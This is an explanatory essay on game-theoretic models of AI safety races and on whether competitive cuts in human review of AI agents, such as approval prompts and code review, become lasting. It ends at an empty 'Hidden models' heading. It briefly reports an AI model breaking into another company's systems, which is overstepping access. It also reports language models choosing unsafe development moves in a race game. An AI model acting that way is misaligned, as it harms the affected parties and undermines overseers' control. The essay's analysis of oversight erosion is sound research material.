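# Repeated AI competition and whether cuts in human oversight become permanent

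## What an oversight level is and what makes a decline a ratchet

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a large language model, that carries out tasks by taking actions such as running commands, editing files, sending messages or moving money. Human oversight is people checking this work. Checking costs wages and slows the agent down, so a firm that uses agents has to decide how much checking to keep, and decide again whenever the agent, the workload or the competition changes. A common worry in AI governance is that competition pushes firms to check less, because a careful firm loses customers to a rival that ships faster by checking less, until the careful firm cuts its checking too. Whether firms behave this way over many decisions is a separate question from whether they can return to their old level of oversight afterwards.

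A firm's oversight level is how much of an AI system's work people check, and how well, before or while that work takes effect, and no single measurement captures it.

### The parts of an oversight level

Coding agents are the best-documented case. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the original default for Claude Code, the company's coding agent, which is to ask the user for approval before running a command or modifying a file. Oversight of such an agent has at least four parts: the share of actions that someone reviews, the time and attention each review gets, the reviewer's skill, and the reviewer's power to stop the agent.

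The share of actions reviewed is the easiest part of an oversight level to count. Users can turn off approval prompts, or tell the agent to stop asking about some kinds of command. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), an analysis of millions of interactions, found that newer users let the agent run with full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while users who had completed 750 sessions did so in more than 40%.

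Attention is harder to measure, and elapsed time can be a misleading proxy for it. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed pull requests (proposed changes to a codebase) written by AI agents. The median wait for a review rose from 3.9 hours in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 13.5 hours in the later half. But the reviewers left fewer and shorter comments on the code, so the pull requests probably spent the extra hours waiting in a queue.

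Showing a prompt does not guarantee that a person checks the action, either. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. The company also hired 1,053 testers and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Testers caught it 13.6% of the time, with the rate falling from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This may understate how often users catch such commands in real work, because the testers had no project of their own at stake and Anthropic was making the case for replacing the prompts. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) found a lower miss rate in a separate experiment. Participants who approved actions one by one let through 96 of the 238 overreaching actions that the prompts showed them, or 40%. In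 both experiments, a log of the prompts would record that a person had reviewed every one of these actions.

The same person can also be strict about one thing and lax about another. Wu, Wermke and colleagues surveyed 203 developers in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) and found that 61% of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code still often approved at least one type of agent action without close review. Careful code review can't catch a file read that exposes a password, because the read leaves no trace in the code.

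Reviewer skill differs from attention because an expert may skim and a novice may read every line without seeing the fault. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) proposes a theory of code review based on what practitioners write about it. The theory separates "reviewer skill" from attention, which it calls "review depth", and traces most influences on review quality through one or the other. Nobody has yet tested the proposed causes as a whole, but the distinction is useful here because a firm can quickly increase attention, but not skill, by ordering it.

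The last part of an oversight level is the power to stop the AI. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) treats meaningful oversight as the ability to monitor an agent in real time and override it, and warns that some actions may be impossible to roll back. This power can change in the opposite direction from the other parts. Anthropic found that more experienced Claude Code users reviewed fewer actions in advance, because they used automatic approval more, but interrupted more often during the work, with interruptions rising from 5% of turns to around 9%.

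A firm's oversight level depends on its review capacity, the stock of skilled people, time, tools and knowledge it can use for oversight. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) similarly distinguish oversight capacity from oversight achieved, and note that cost or negligence can lead an organisation to forgo checks it is able to make. They add a third quantity, oversight demand, which is how much oversight the work needs. A firm can raise its oversight level next year at little cost if its reviewers are idle this year, but not if it has let them go.

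The oversight level as defined here counts only checks by people, so a lower level need not mean less safety. Claude Code's auto mode, now the default on most plans, has an automated classifier check each action instead of asking the user to approve it. In the test with the planted commands, the testers blocked 13.6% of the commands they faced, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The programmer Simon Willison agrees that this is better than asking people to click "OK" every few steps, but notes that the dangerous action would still have gone ahead in 11% of cases.

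### The race that happens once

The formal study of competition over AI safety began with *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), which models n teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random from 0 to μ, and chooses a safety level s only once, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, so precautions slow it down, and the highest score wins. The winner's project succeeds with probability s and ends in disaster for every team with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) gives the example of e = 0.4, at which a team regards a rival's victory as 40% as bad as disaster.

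Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, its own included, and that all have chosen the same s. A team that shaves a small amount ε off its safety raises its chance of winning by about ε/μ. Winning, compared with watching a rival win, is worth s × e, so the expected gain is εse/μ. The cost is a greater risk of disaster in the cases where the team would have won anyway. Each team wins one time in n, so that cost is ε/n. Teams have no reason to cut further once gain and cost are equal, which happens at

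s = μ/(en),

or at full safety, s = 1, if μ is at least as large as en. With μ = 1 and e = 1, two teams settle at a safety level of 0.5. Five teams settle at 0.2, and the chance of disaster is then 80%. If enmity falls by half, two teams go back to full safety.

The result explains how rivalry can lower safety even when every team wants to avoid the disaster, but it concerns a single choice. Armstrong and colleagues mention a dynamic process in a footnote as a possible refinement, and *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) classes the model among static games, where decisions are made once and for all. Firms that deploy agents instead set a level of review, see how things go, and set it again.

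A one-shot model leaves out retaliation, because no firm can respond to a rival's move. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that participants in a laboratory race were more likely to choose the unsafe option after their opponent had chosen it in the previous round. The model also omits learning. A firm finds out how often an agent errs only by using it, and reviewers change their habits as they get used to the agent. Finally, the model omits depletion, in which cutting review in one period may use up the review capacity that the firm would need in the next.

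### Two firms and many rounds

In a small example with these additions, firms A and B sell software that coding agents write. A round is a period in which each firm sets or revises its oversight level after seeing some of what its rival did. To keep the arithmetic simple, each firm either keeps full review or cuts it. The payoffs are invented profits per round.

| | B keeps full review | B cuts review |
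|---|---|---|
| A keeps full review | A earns 10, B earns 10 | A earns 6, B earns 13 |
| A cuts review | A earns 13, B earns 6 | A earns 8, B earns 8 |

A single round is a prisoner's dilemma. If B keeps full review, A earns 13 by cutting review and 10 by keeping it. If B cuts, A earns 8 by cutting and 6 by keeping. A therefore earns more by cutting whatever B does, and the same holds for B. So both cut and earn 8 each, although each would have earned 10 if both had kept full review.

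Some evidence supports the temptation in the example. Anthropic reports that, among business customers who adopted auto mode, its users ship about 25% more pull requests, though keen and productive users may have been more likely to switch. The loss to both firms when both cut oversight, however, is an assumption. If the agents err so rarely that review catches almost nothing, mutual cutting might earn each firm 11 instead of 8. Both would still cut, and neither would have reason to regret it. The payoffs also leave out any harm to customers and outsiders, which may be the larger part of the problem.

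When firms compete over many rounds, each has to weigh today's gain against its later consequences. A firm's discount factor is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much it values next round's payoff relative to this round's. At a discount factor of 0.9, a profit of 10 in the next round counts as 9 today, and a profit of 10 two rounds away counts as 8.1. A firm that is short of cash and may not survive the year has a low discount factor, so a rival's threat to retaliate next round will have little effect on it. If the discount factor is high enough, firms facing the same payoffs can sustain mutual restraint.

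### When a decline becomes a ratchet

Suppose both firms have cut review and the pressure then disappears, because B leaves the market or customers start to insist on human review. In the payoffs above, A can return to full review at no cost. Real firms face a restoration cost, which is what a firm must spend or forgo to return to an oversight level it has left. This cost can be close to zero when only a setting has to change. For example, a Claude Code user leaves auto mode by pressing two keys. Rebuilding a team that knows a codebase well enough to spot a bad change takes far longer.

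A high restoration cost can produce hysteresis, meaning that a system's state depends on its past, so undoing the cause does not undo the effect. Iron, for example, stays magnetised after the magnet is removed. Two firms with identical agents, rivals and customers could have different oversight levels because one of them went through a price war three years ago. Hysteresis can also keep oversight high, as when a firm keeps experienced reviewers whom it would not hire today. A ratchet is the one-sided case, in which oversight falls more easily than it rises, so temporary pressure leaves a lasting decline.

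Armstrong and colleagues use the phrase "ratchet effect" more loosely, for each team cutting its safety a little in response to the others until they reach equilibrium. Their formula allows the level to rise again. If three of five teams drop out, safety goes straight back from 0.2 to 0.5. *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration* (2026) finds an "institutional ratchet" closer to the stricter sense in some American welfare systems, where routines drift in one direction and are harder to reverse than they were to adopt. The study ties this ratchet to particular arrangements, including oversight that comes only after the algorithm has produced its output, rather than to welfare AI in general.

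### Three claims that need separate evidence

People who describe a race to the bottom tend to conflate three claims: that oversight is falling, that competition causes the fall, and that the fall is hard to reverse.

Whether oversight is falling depends on which part of it is measured. Yu and colleagues found that the reviewers they followed approved 27.9% of agents' pull requests in the earliest tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the latest tenth, while their comments per review fell by 22%, which looks like a decline in attention. The Claude Code figures are more ambiguous because interruptions and automatic approvals rose together. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) takes them as a sign that oversight changes form with experience instead of disappearing.

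Measuring a fall in oversight, even accurately, does not establish its cause. A competitive decline is a cut in oversight that a firm would not have made if its rivals had kept theirs. A reliability-driven decline is a cut made because the AI makes fewer errors, so checking catches too few to justify the effort. Yu and colleagues think habituation is the likelier explanation of their data but cannot rule out that the agents' code improved. At Anthropic, human interventions per Claude Code session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025 while the agent's success rate on the hardest internal tasks doubled, which fits growing reliability at least as well as rivalry. Tiredness is another possible cause, and staff would tire of prompts even at a firm with no rivals. The software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and skipping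 review when short of time, though competition may contribute to the deadlines.

Whether a cut in oversight can be reversed is a separate question from whether oversight has fallen and whether rivalry pushes it down. Rivalry can lower oversight only for as long as the rivalry lasts, as in the one-shot formula. A firm with no competitors can dismiss its reviewers because the agent seems reliable, then find that it cannot replace them when a new version turns out worse. Rivalry can also push oversight down while the overall level rises, because regulators or customers push it up harder. Even where oversight has not fallen, a cut might be hard to undo once made.

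Four mechanisms might make a decline in oversight last, whatever started it. Reviewers may lose skills they no longer practise, and *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that even the act of overseeing an agent erodes the abilities oversight requires. Firms that have paid for automated workflows may be unable to recover the money if they return to human review. Designs with little oversight may persist through lock-in, where a design stays dominant because others already use it, even when a better one exists. Norms may shift through the normalization of deviance, in which a group comes to treat a departure from its own safety rule as normal because nothing bad has followed.

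## How competition moves safety choices from round to round

When a rival cuts corners on safety, a firm can do the same, keep its own safety level, or wait to see whether the cut backfires. In the one-shot race, firms choose only once, so they can't respond in any of these ways. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race with many rounds, in which each developer can react to the other's last move. Researchers have since had people and language models play almost the same game.

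### The repeated race

Two teams compete to be first to dominate a field of AI, which takes W rounds of safe work. In each round a team plays either Safe or Unsafe. Safe work costs c and proceeds at speed 1. Unsafe work skips the cost and proceeds at speed s, which is greater than 1, so a team that always plays Unsafe finishes in W/s rounds. (Here c and s stand for cost and speed, not capability and safety as in the one-shot race.) Each round the market pays a benefit b, which the teams split in proportion to their speed. With probability q, users discover that an unsafe team has cut corners and refuse its product. That team then earns nothing in the round, and a safe rival receives all of b.

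| A plays | B plays | A's payoff in the round | With c = 1, b = 4, s = 1.5, q = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | b/2 − c | 1.0 |
| Safe | Unsafe | (1 − q)b/(s + 1) + qb − c | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | Safe | (1 − q)sb/(s + 1) | 2.4 |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | (1 − q²)b/2 | 2.0 |

In the right-hand column, Unsafe earns a team more than Safe whatever its rival does, just as cutting review did in the example of firms A and B. Unlike in that example, two unsafe teams also earn more than two safe ones, because they split the same market and save the cost of precautions.

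In addition to the payoffs in the table, the first team to finish wins a prize B, which is far larger than b, and teams that tie share it. A team that has played Unsafe also risks a setback that wipes out everything it has earned. The probability of a setback is r for a team that always plays Unsafe and proportionally lower for a team that plays it only some of the time. If users never discover unsafe work, the risk of a setback is the only reason for two teams to prefer that both work safely.

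Han and colleagues compare three strategies. Always Safe and Always Unsafe never change. Conditionally Safe starts with Safe and then copies the rival's previous move, so it retaliates against an unsafe move but returns to Safe after the rival does. In a population of 100, players meet in pairs and tend to imitate those who earn more. Of any two strategies, the one with the larger sum of earnings against its own kind and against the other spreads more easily.

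### When safe play spreads

In a short race the prize outweighs everything the market pays along the way, so only the prize matters. Two safe teams share it, which gives each B/2W per round. A safe team that meets an unsafe one gets nothing. An unsafe team earns sB/W per round against a safe team and sB/2W against another unsafe team, provided it avoids the setback. Safe play therefore spreads when

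B/2W > (1 − r) × 3sB/2W, or r > 1 − 1/(3s).

With s = 1.5, imitation leads the population to safe play only if the risk of a setback, r, exceeds 0.78. But two safe teams earn more than two unsafe ones once r exceeds 1 − 1/s, or 0.33. When r is between 0.33 and 0.78, imitation leads the population to unsafe play even though every team would be better off if all were safe.

Reciprocity doesn't help in a short race, because Conditionally Safe has the same threshold as Always Safe. An unsafe rival gains half a step in the first round, and a team that copies it from then on only keeps the gap constant. The rival loses some market income to this retaliation but still wins the prize. Detection is also weak, because a team that users catch loses one round's income but stays ahead.

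In a long race, market income adds up over the rounds and the prize hardly matters. An unsafe team that meets a team playing Conditionally Safe has an advantage in only one of the many rounds. The thresholds below follow from the formulas of Han and colleagues, with the same values of c, b and s.

| | Two safe teams earn more than two unsafe ones | Always Safe spreads | Conditionally Safe spreads |
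|---|---|---|---|
| Short race | r above 0.33 | r above 0.78 | r above 0.78 |
| Long race, no detection | r above 0.50 | r above 0.64 | r above 0.25 |
| Long race, 50% chance of detection | r above 0.33 | at any r | r above 0.17 |

Without detection, safe play spreads once risk reaches 0.64, and reciprocity lowers that threshold to 0.25. With frequent detection, Always Safe does better than Conditionally Safe, because a team that copies an unsafe rival loses the chance to take the whole market when users catch that rival.

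Safe play spreads less easily when there are more competitors. With five teams in a short race, it spreads only when r exceeds 0.94, because a larger group is more likely to contain at least one unsafe team, which then wins. In the group version, teams playing Conditionally Safe also abandon safety as soon as any one member does.

Between 0.25 and 0.50, the second row of the table, safe play spreads even though the teams would earn more if they all took risks. Han and colleagues conclude that policy should encourage risk-taking in this range. But they measure welfare only by the developers' average payoff, so their conclusion doesn't apply to a firm whose unchecked agents harm customers or the public.

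### How people play the race

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, from July 2026, put people in this race. Han is one of its two authors, so it isn't an independent check on the model. The researchers recruited 471 participants online and 340 finished. The main analysis covers 338 people in 172 pairs. Each participant ran a company, which advanced 1 step with a Safe move and 1.5 steps with an Unsafe move. The right-hand column of the first table shows the round payoffs, and the prize was 100 units, worth £2. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each round, which gives nine rounds on average.

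The risk was private and fell only on companies that won or tied. Such a company lost everything with a probability equal to the share of its moves that were Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. From the second round onwards, participants played Unsafe 64% of the time in the 10% group and 56% of the time in both the 60% and 90% groups. The data did not support the preregistered prediction that people would play more safely at 90% than at 60%. Participants' taste for risk, measured in a separate gambling task, also did not predict Unsafe play.

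These choices reduced players' expected earnings at the higher risk levels. In a race of nine rounds, two players who always choose Safe expect 59 units each. Two who always choose Unsafe expect about 61 units each at a maximum risk of 10%, 27 at 60% and 7 at 90%. But the rules also give players a strong incentive to choose Unsafe occasionally. Against a rival who always chooses Safe, a player can take the whole prize by choosing Unsafe once in nine rounds, and even in the 90% group the risk of losing everything is then only 10%.

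The evolutionary model predicts a much sharper response to risk than people showed. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) reports that, under the main reference setting, the model predicts 99%, 98% and 2% Unsafe play for the three groups. The model fit the human data better when the experimenters assumed that players imitate success only weakly and often switch strategy at random. The thresholds are therefore better read as showing the direction of each incentive's effect than as forecasts of how people will behave.

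The effect of falling behind, which gives the experiment its title, rests on weaker evidence. In the fullest regression, each step of lead cuts the odds of an Unsafe move by about a quarter when both players chose Safe in the previous round. That estimate is barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it is not significant when the regression leaves out how the player opened the game (p = 0.113). After a player's own Unsafe move, the relationship disappears or reverses. The analysis was also exploratory, since the researchers turned to it after their registered predictions had failed.

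### Responding to the rival and repeating oneself

Players responded much more clearly to their rival's last move than to their own. In the regression that enters each influence separately, covering 2,888 choices, the coefficient on the rival's last move is 0.86 (standard error 0.12), and the coefficient on the player's own last move is 0.02 (standard error 0.13). The odds of playing Unsafe are therefore about 2.4 times as high after the rival plays Unsafe as after the rival plays Safe, while the player's own last move barely changes them. Since people played Unsafe 58% of the time overall, this corresponds to a rate of roughly 46% after the rival played Safe and 67% after the rival played Unsafe.

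A second, preregistered analysis allows each pair its own general level of Unsafe play. The coefficient on the rival's last move then falls to 0.28 and just misses significance (p = 0.057), so part of the apparent response to rivals may reflect some pairs being more reckless than others throughout. The coefficient on the player's own last move is −0.62, meaning that people tended to switch back to Safe after an Unsafe move when the rival had played Safe and the two were level. The estimated strength of people's reactions to rivals differs between the two analyses, but neither shows that one Unsafe move makes the same person's next one more likely.

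People who opened with Unsafe played it somewhat more often later, so some of them may have had a lasting inclination to take risks. But this link weakens once the regression controls for the most recent moves.

These results matter for the idea of a ratchet because Unsafe moves in this game don't deplete a company's ability to play Safe later. A Safe move has the same penalty after ten Unsafe moves as after none, and later Safe moves even dilute the risk that earlier Unsafe ones built up. Only a company's position in the race carries over. Unsafe play could still persist if players copy each other. Two players who copy each other exactly and both start with Unsafe will never play Safe, even though neither would have to rebuild anything before switching.

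People copy much less faithfully than that. If the first regression measures cause and effect, which the experimenters caution against assuming, one extra Unsafe move by A would raise B's chance of playing Unsafe in the next round by about 21 percentage points. B's response would then raise A's chance in the following round by 21% of 21 points, or about 4 points. The effect would almost disappear within three rounds. A lasting decline in safety in this game would need some continuing pressure, such as the prize, and would ease when that pressure ended. The experiment can't show whether firms could recover as easily, because its players had no reviewers to cut.

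### Language models in the same race

In August 2026 Pham and colleagues, a team that includes both researchers from the human experiment, had seven language models play the two-player game, each against a copy of itself. Over the first five rounds, some models played Unsafe more often than the human average and others less often.

| Player | Unsafe moves, rounds 1 to 5 |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
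| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| People | 56% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 73% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 83% |

The seventh model, Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite, fell between the other two Gemini models. People varied far more than copies of one model did, a larger difference that does not show up in the averages. When the researchers grouped similar sequences of moves, they found eleven common patterns, and the human participants showed all of them. Claude Opus 5 showed only two, and 95% of GPT-5-nano's games fell into three. GPT-5.4-nano was an exception, as about half of its games fit none of the patterns.

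Most of the language models also respond to different things than people do. The researchers fitted a statistical model to each kind of player to see which facts best predict the next move. For people, the rival's last move carried 48% of the predictive weight and the player's own last move 6%. This analysis reuses the data from the human experiment, so it doesn't independently support the earlier finding. Among the language models, only Claude Sonnet 5 clearly resembled people, at 51% for the rival's last move. GPT-5-nano's play depended mainly on the gap between the two companies. The stated risk mattered most for two of the Gemini models, and Gemini-3-Flash went from 100% Unsafe play at a maximum risk of 10% to 54% at 90%, a far larger change than people made.

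Instructions had an even stronger effect. Describing a company's executive as risk-seeking instead of cautious raised Unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. A firm that let a language model set its oversight level might therefore learn more about how the model would respond to rivals from the model's instructions than from experiments with people. Firms using the same model with similar instructions could also raise or lower oversight together, though games between copies of a model are weak evidence of how it would treat a different kind of opponent.

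The models may also have had trouble following the game. The researchers tested comprehension in detail on a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but updated the state of the race correctly only 22%.

### A written rule for responding to a rival

Developers of the most capable AI models publish frameworks setting out which safeguards they will apply as their models grow more dangerous. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) allows the company to lower the safeguards it requires in an area if another developer releases a highly capable system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It may then lower its requirements only if it judges that overall risk will not meaningfully increase and publicly acknowledges the change. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's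 and share information to support that claim, which the framework says is "to avoid a race to the bottom on safety".

Like Conditionally Safe, the clause makes one developer's safeguards depend on another's conduct, but it is more cautious. It permits a reduction without requiring one, and the reduced safeguards must stay stronger than the rival's. If several developers followed such a clause faithfully, none could use it to undercut the others, and the least careful developer's safeguards would set the lower limit for everyone else's. If that developer relaxed its safeguards year after year, the others could keep relaxing theirs too, as long as they stayed slightly more careful.

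The limits could be weaker in practice for two reasons. First, a dangerous release by a rival raises the risk the world already faces, so a cut by OpenAI adds less to the total. This makes the condition about overall risk easier to meet during a race. Second, the clause has no rule for restoring the old requirement if the rival later improves, whereas Conditionally Safe returns to Safe in the next round. OpenAI could still raise its safeguards again for other reasons.

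The clause drew immediate criticism, Fortune (2025) reported. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate framework for its legal duties and described the Preparedness Framework as still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. In August the company said it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). On 1 September OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still applied the framework to a new model and linked to the announcement of the April 2025 version. The clause was therefore probably still in force at that date, but the rewrite may change or remove it.

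The clause shows that OpenAI, a leading developer, expected its rivals' conduct to affect its own safeguards and reserved the right to respond, but not that it has ever used that right. OpenAI was tightening its practices in August 2026, when it kept its largest planned training run on hold after one of its models had broken into another company's systems. Its policy paper *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* also favours pacing AI development through collective action among developers, together with government measures. A developer that ties its restraint to its rivals' may therefore use that link to maintain safeguards as well as to excuse cutting them.

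### From development races to human review

In the race models, a team practises safety while it develops a product. OpenAI's clause applies closer to deployment, and the framework lists human oversight of a model's actions among its safeguards. But the framework covers only severe harm, which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Most decisions about how closely to review a coding agent's work involve far less potential harm.

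A firm deciding how much human review to keep usually faces competition with no fixed end. It earns money from its agents month after month, so its situation is more like the long race, where reciprocity and detection both have some effect. A firm that expects one big contract, or the chance to capture a new market, to decide the competition is closer to the short race. The same industry could contain both kinds of firm, and they would respond differently to the same cut in human review by a rival.

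Conditionally Safe also depends on seeing what the rival did. In the experiment, each player learned the other's move after every round. Firms can see when a rival releases a product and what it charges, but they can rarely see how carefully its staff read an agent's work. A firm may therefore mistake a rival's better agents for weaker oversight and cut its own review in response. It may also fail to notice a real cut. Customers have the same difficulty, which lowers the chance of detection that makes steady safety worthwhile in the long race.

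An unsafe team's mistake often harms others too. In the basic model, a setback destroys only the unsafe team's own earnings. Han and colleagues examine a version in which it destroys the rival's earnings as well. In that version, the threshold for Conditionally Safe in the long race without detection rises from 0.25 to 0.50. A safe team gains less from its own caution when an unsafe rival's setback can destroy its earnings. Poor review of deployed agents can also harm people outside both firms, and none of these payoffs includes that harm.

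The speed advantage from skipping review is large when agents finish work faster than people can read it and small when something else causes the delay. Two firms may also cut review in the same month because their agents have become more reliable, rather than in response to each other.

The largest difference is that the race has no restoration cost. A team that returns to Safe bears the same cost c as if it had never left.

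## When repeated interaction sustains restraint

Firms that expect to compete for years can sometimes keep each other from cutting human review without a contract or a regulator. A firm that cuts review gains at first, but its rival can respond by cutting review too, and the first firm may then lose more profit than it gained. The calculations below assume that a firm can return to full review for free.

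### The grim trigger

In the example of firms A and B, each earns 10 per round when both keep full review and 8 when both cut it. If only one cuts, it earns 13 and its rival earns 6. Suppose each firm sees the other's choice at the end of each round and follows a grim trigger, meaning it keeps full review until its rival cuts once, then cuts forever.

If A never cuts, it earns 10 in every round. With a discount factor of δ, those profits are worth 10 + 10δ + 10δ² and so on today, which adds up to 10/(1 − δ). If A cuts now, it earns 13 once and 8 in every later round, which is worth 13 + 8δ/(1 − δ). A therefore keeps full review if

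10/(1 − δ) ≥ 13 + 8δ/(1 − δ), or δ ≥ (13 − 10)/(13 − 8) = 0.6.

The numerator is A's gain from cutting first, and the denominator is the drop in A's profit per round once B retaliates. At a discount factor of 0.9, keeping review is worth 100 to A and cutting it is worth 85. At 0.5, keeping review is worth 20 and cutting it is worth 21, so A cuts.

B's threat is credible because, once A cuts in every round, B also earns more by cutting.

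Under a grim trigger, a single mistake ends restraint permanently. If A buys better agents and B mistakes the result for a cut in review, B cuts its own review for good and A follows. With a 5% chance of such a mistake in each round, restraint has only a 36% chance of lasting 20 rounds. Once restraint fails, oversight stays low even though neither firm would have to pay anything to raise it. The firms could talk and start again, but a firm that expects this has less to fear from cheating.

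Under a milder strategy, both firms cut review for a fixed number of rounds and then restore it in full. One round of punishment is too weak to deter cheating at any discount factor, because the cheater gains 3 and then loses only 2. Two rounds work if the discount factor is at least 0.82, and three if it is at least 0.69. Firms that want to allow for mistakes therefore need more patience than the grim trigger requires, and a restoration cost low enough for both to return to full review.

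### Cuts that rivals notice late

Suppose B sees A's cut only after L rounds. A earns 13 in each of those rounds before its profit falls to 8, so A keeps full review if

10 ≥ 13(1 − δ^L) + 8δ^L, or δ^L ≥ 0.6.

The minimum discount factor rises from 0.6 to 0.77 with a delay of two rounds, to 0.88 with four, and to 0.96 with twelve.

How quickly a rival discovers a cut matters more than the length of a round. A firm that values next year's profit at 90% of this year's will keep full review as long as its rival would discover a cut within about 4.8 years. If it values next year's profit at only half, perhaps because it may not survive that long, it will cut if it can hide the cut for nine months. These figures depend on invented payoffs, but slow detection and impatience weaken restraint in any such example because both make later punishment count for less when a firm decides whether to cut.

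B's profit drops from 10 to 6 as soon as A cuts, but in a real market B would see only that it was losing business. It could not tell from that alone whether A had cut review, found a cheaper supplier or bought a better agent.

### What the folk theorem permits

The grim trigger is one way of reaching outcomes covered by the folk theorem, which applies when players meet repeatedly, with no known last round, and see each other's moves. If they are patient enough, they can sustain any average payoffs the game can produce, provided each player gets more than it could guarantee itself whatever its rival does. In the example, a firm can guarantee itself 8 by cutting review.

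Full review by both firms, at 10 each, meets that condition, and so do many worse arrangements. The firms could take turns cutting review and average 9.5 each. B could also cut in every third round while A always keeps full review. A would then average 8.7 and B 11, and A would accept this because it would otherwise get 8. Both firms cutting in every round is also an equilibrium, however impatient the firms are, because neither can gain by changing only its own behaviour. Repetition therefore makes restraint possible but doesn't by itself make it likely, since the outcome depends on what the firms expect of each other.

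For some payoffs, even unlimited patience can't sustain restraint. If two firms earn 11 each when both cut full review, as they might when agents rarely err, each firm can guarantee itself 11 by cutting, and no threat will make it keep full review for 10.

### Two developers and a shared disaster

Fudenberg and Koh, economists at MIT and Columbia, asked in September 2026 when two profit-maximising AI developers would slow down without government intervention. In their model, each firm chooses at every moment a development speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (racing at full speed). Its capability is the sum of its past speeds. A safety threshold, which represents progress in safety research and institutions, rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1.

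Once the more capable firm passes the threshold, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits forever. There is no such risk while both stay at or below it. The hazard λ is the rate of disaster per unit of time. A hazard of 0.5, for example, means a 39% chance of disaster over one unit of time.

Until then, a firm with capability A facing a rival with capability A′ earns profit at the rate e^(αA − βA′). The firm's own progress raises its profit at rate α, and the rival's progress lowers it at the smaller rate β. If α = 2 and β = 1, each firm's profit grows by a factor of about 2.7 when both gain one unit of capability.

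Two firms level with each other and with the threshold can either race forever or pace. Pacing means advancing together at speed g without ever passing the threshold. With g = 0.5, profits grow at rate 1 if the firms race and 0.5 if they pace. Racing also adds a hazard λ, so racing together is worth more than pacing only if λ is below 0.5. In general, this lower cutoff is (1 − g)(α − β).

A higher cutoff applies when a firm expects its rival to race whatever happens. If a firm with a small lead stands exactly on the threshold, it can avoid the hazard by pacing until the rival catches up, but its own capability grows more slowly while the rival keeps racing. The firm loses (1 − g)α in growth, which is 1 here, so slowing down unilaterally is worthwhile only at hazards above 1.

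The table covers one hazard from each region, using the discount rate of 3 from Fudenberg and Koh's illustrations. Values are multiples of a firm's initial profit rate.

| Hazard above the threshold | Value of pacing together | Value of racing together | What can be an equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.44 | Racing only |
| 0.75 | 0.40 | 0.36 | Racing or pacing |
| 1.50 | 0.40 | 0.29 | Pacing only |

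At a hazard of 0.75, both firms would rather pace, but each will race if it expects the other to. In Fudenberg and Koh's example, a leader facing a rival committed to racing earns 0.3396 by pacing until the rival catches up and 0.3448 by racing at once, a difference of about 1.5%. A small change in what the leader expects of the rival could therefore reverse its decision.

Faster safety progress lowers both cutoffs. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.8, they fall to 0.2 and 0.4, because pacing gives up less growth. When the hazard is constant, the discount rate doesn't affect the cutoffs, since rivals in the basic model respond immediately to a change of speed. If the hazard grows as capability runs further ahead of safety, patience makes pacing more attractive, because the worst risks of a race come late.

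Restraint also depends on where the firms start. If they are already above the threshold, pausing means giving up growth while still facing the hazard until safety catches up. At a hazard of 0.75, two level firms following the pacing strategy will pause only if they are less than about 0.04 units above the threshold. Otherwise they race forever. Two racing firms would cover that distance by the time their profits had risen 9%, so a short lapse could become permanent even though both would have preferred never to start racing.

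### Why low risk rules cooperation out

In this model, firms can't cooperate when the danger is small. A firm that starts level with its rival and races forever always sets the frontier, so it faces the same risk as if both raced. It also earns at least as much as if both raced, because the rival can be no further ahead than it would be by racing too. The firm can therefore secure the value of racing together, whatever its rival threatens. Below the lower cutoff, that value exceeds the value of pacing.

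A grim trigger doesn't change this. Fudenberg and Koh show that, as long as the hazard never exceeds the upper cutoff, firms on the threshold can sustain permanent pacing if and only if they value it at least as much as a race. If firms also discount the future heavily enough, racing is the only outcome that any strategy can sustain when they start level on the threshold. In the region where both racing and pacing are possible, very patient firms can earn more by taking turns at risky development than by pacing. This resembles the turn-taking in the folk theorem, and it exposes the public to disasters that pacing would avoid.

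Partial progress on safety can therefore increase the risk of disaster. At a hazard of 0.6, the firms can pace and face no risk. If better safeguards reduce the hazard to 0.4, they can no longer sustain pacing and face a 33% chance of disaster in each unit of time. This result depends on the firms counting only lost profits as harm. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms that also counted losses to society would find it easier to pace.

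### Hidden models

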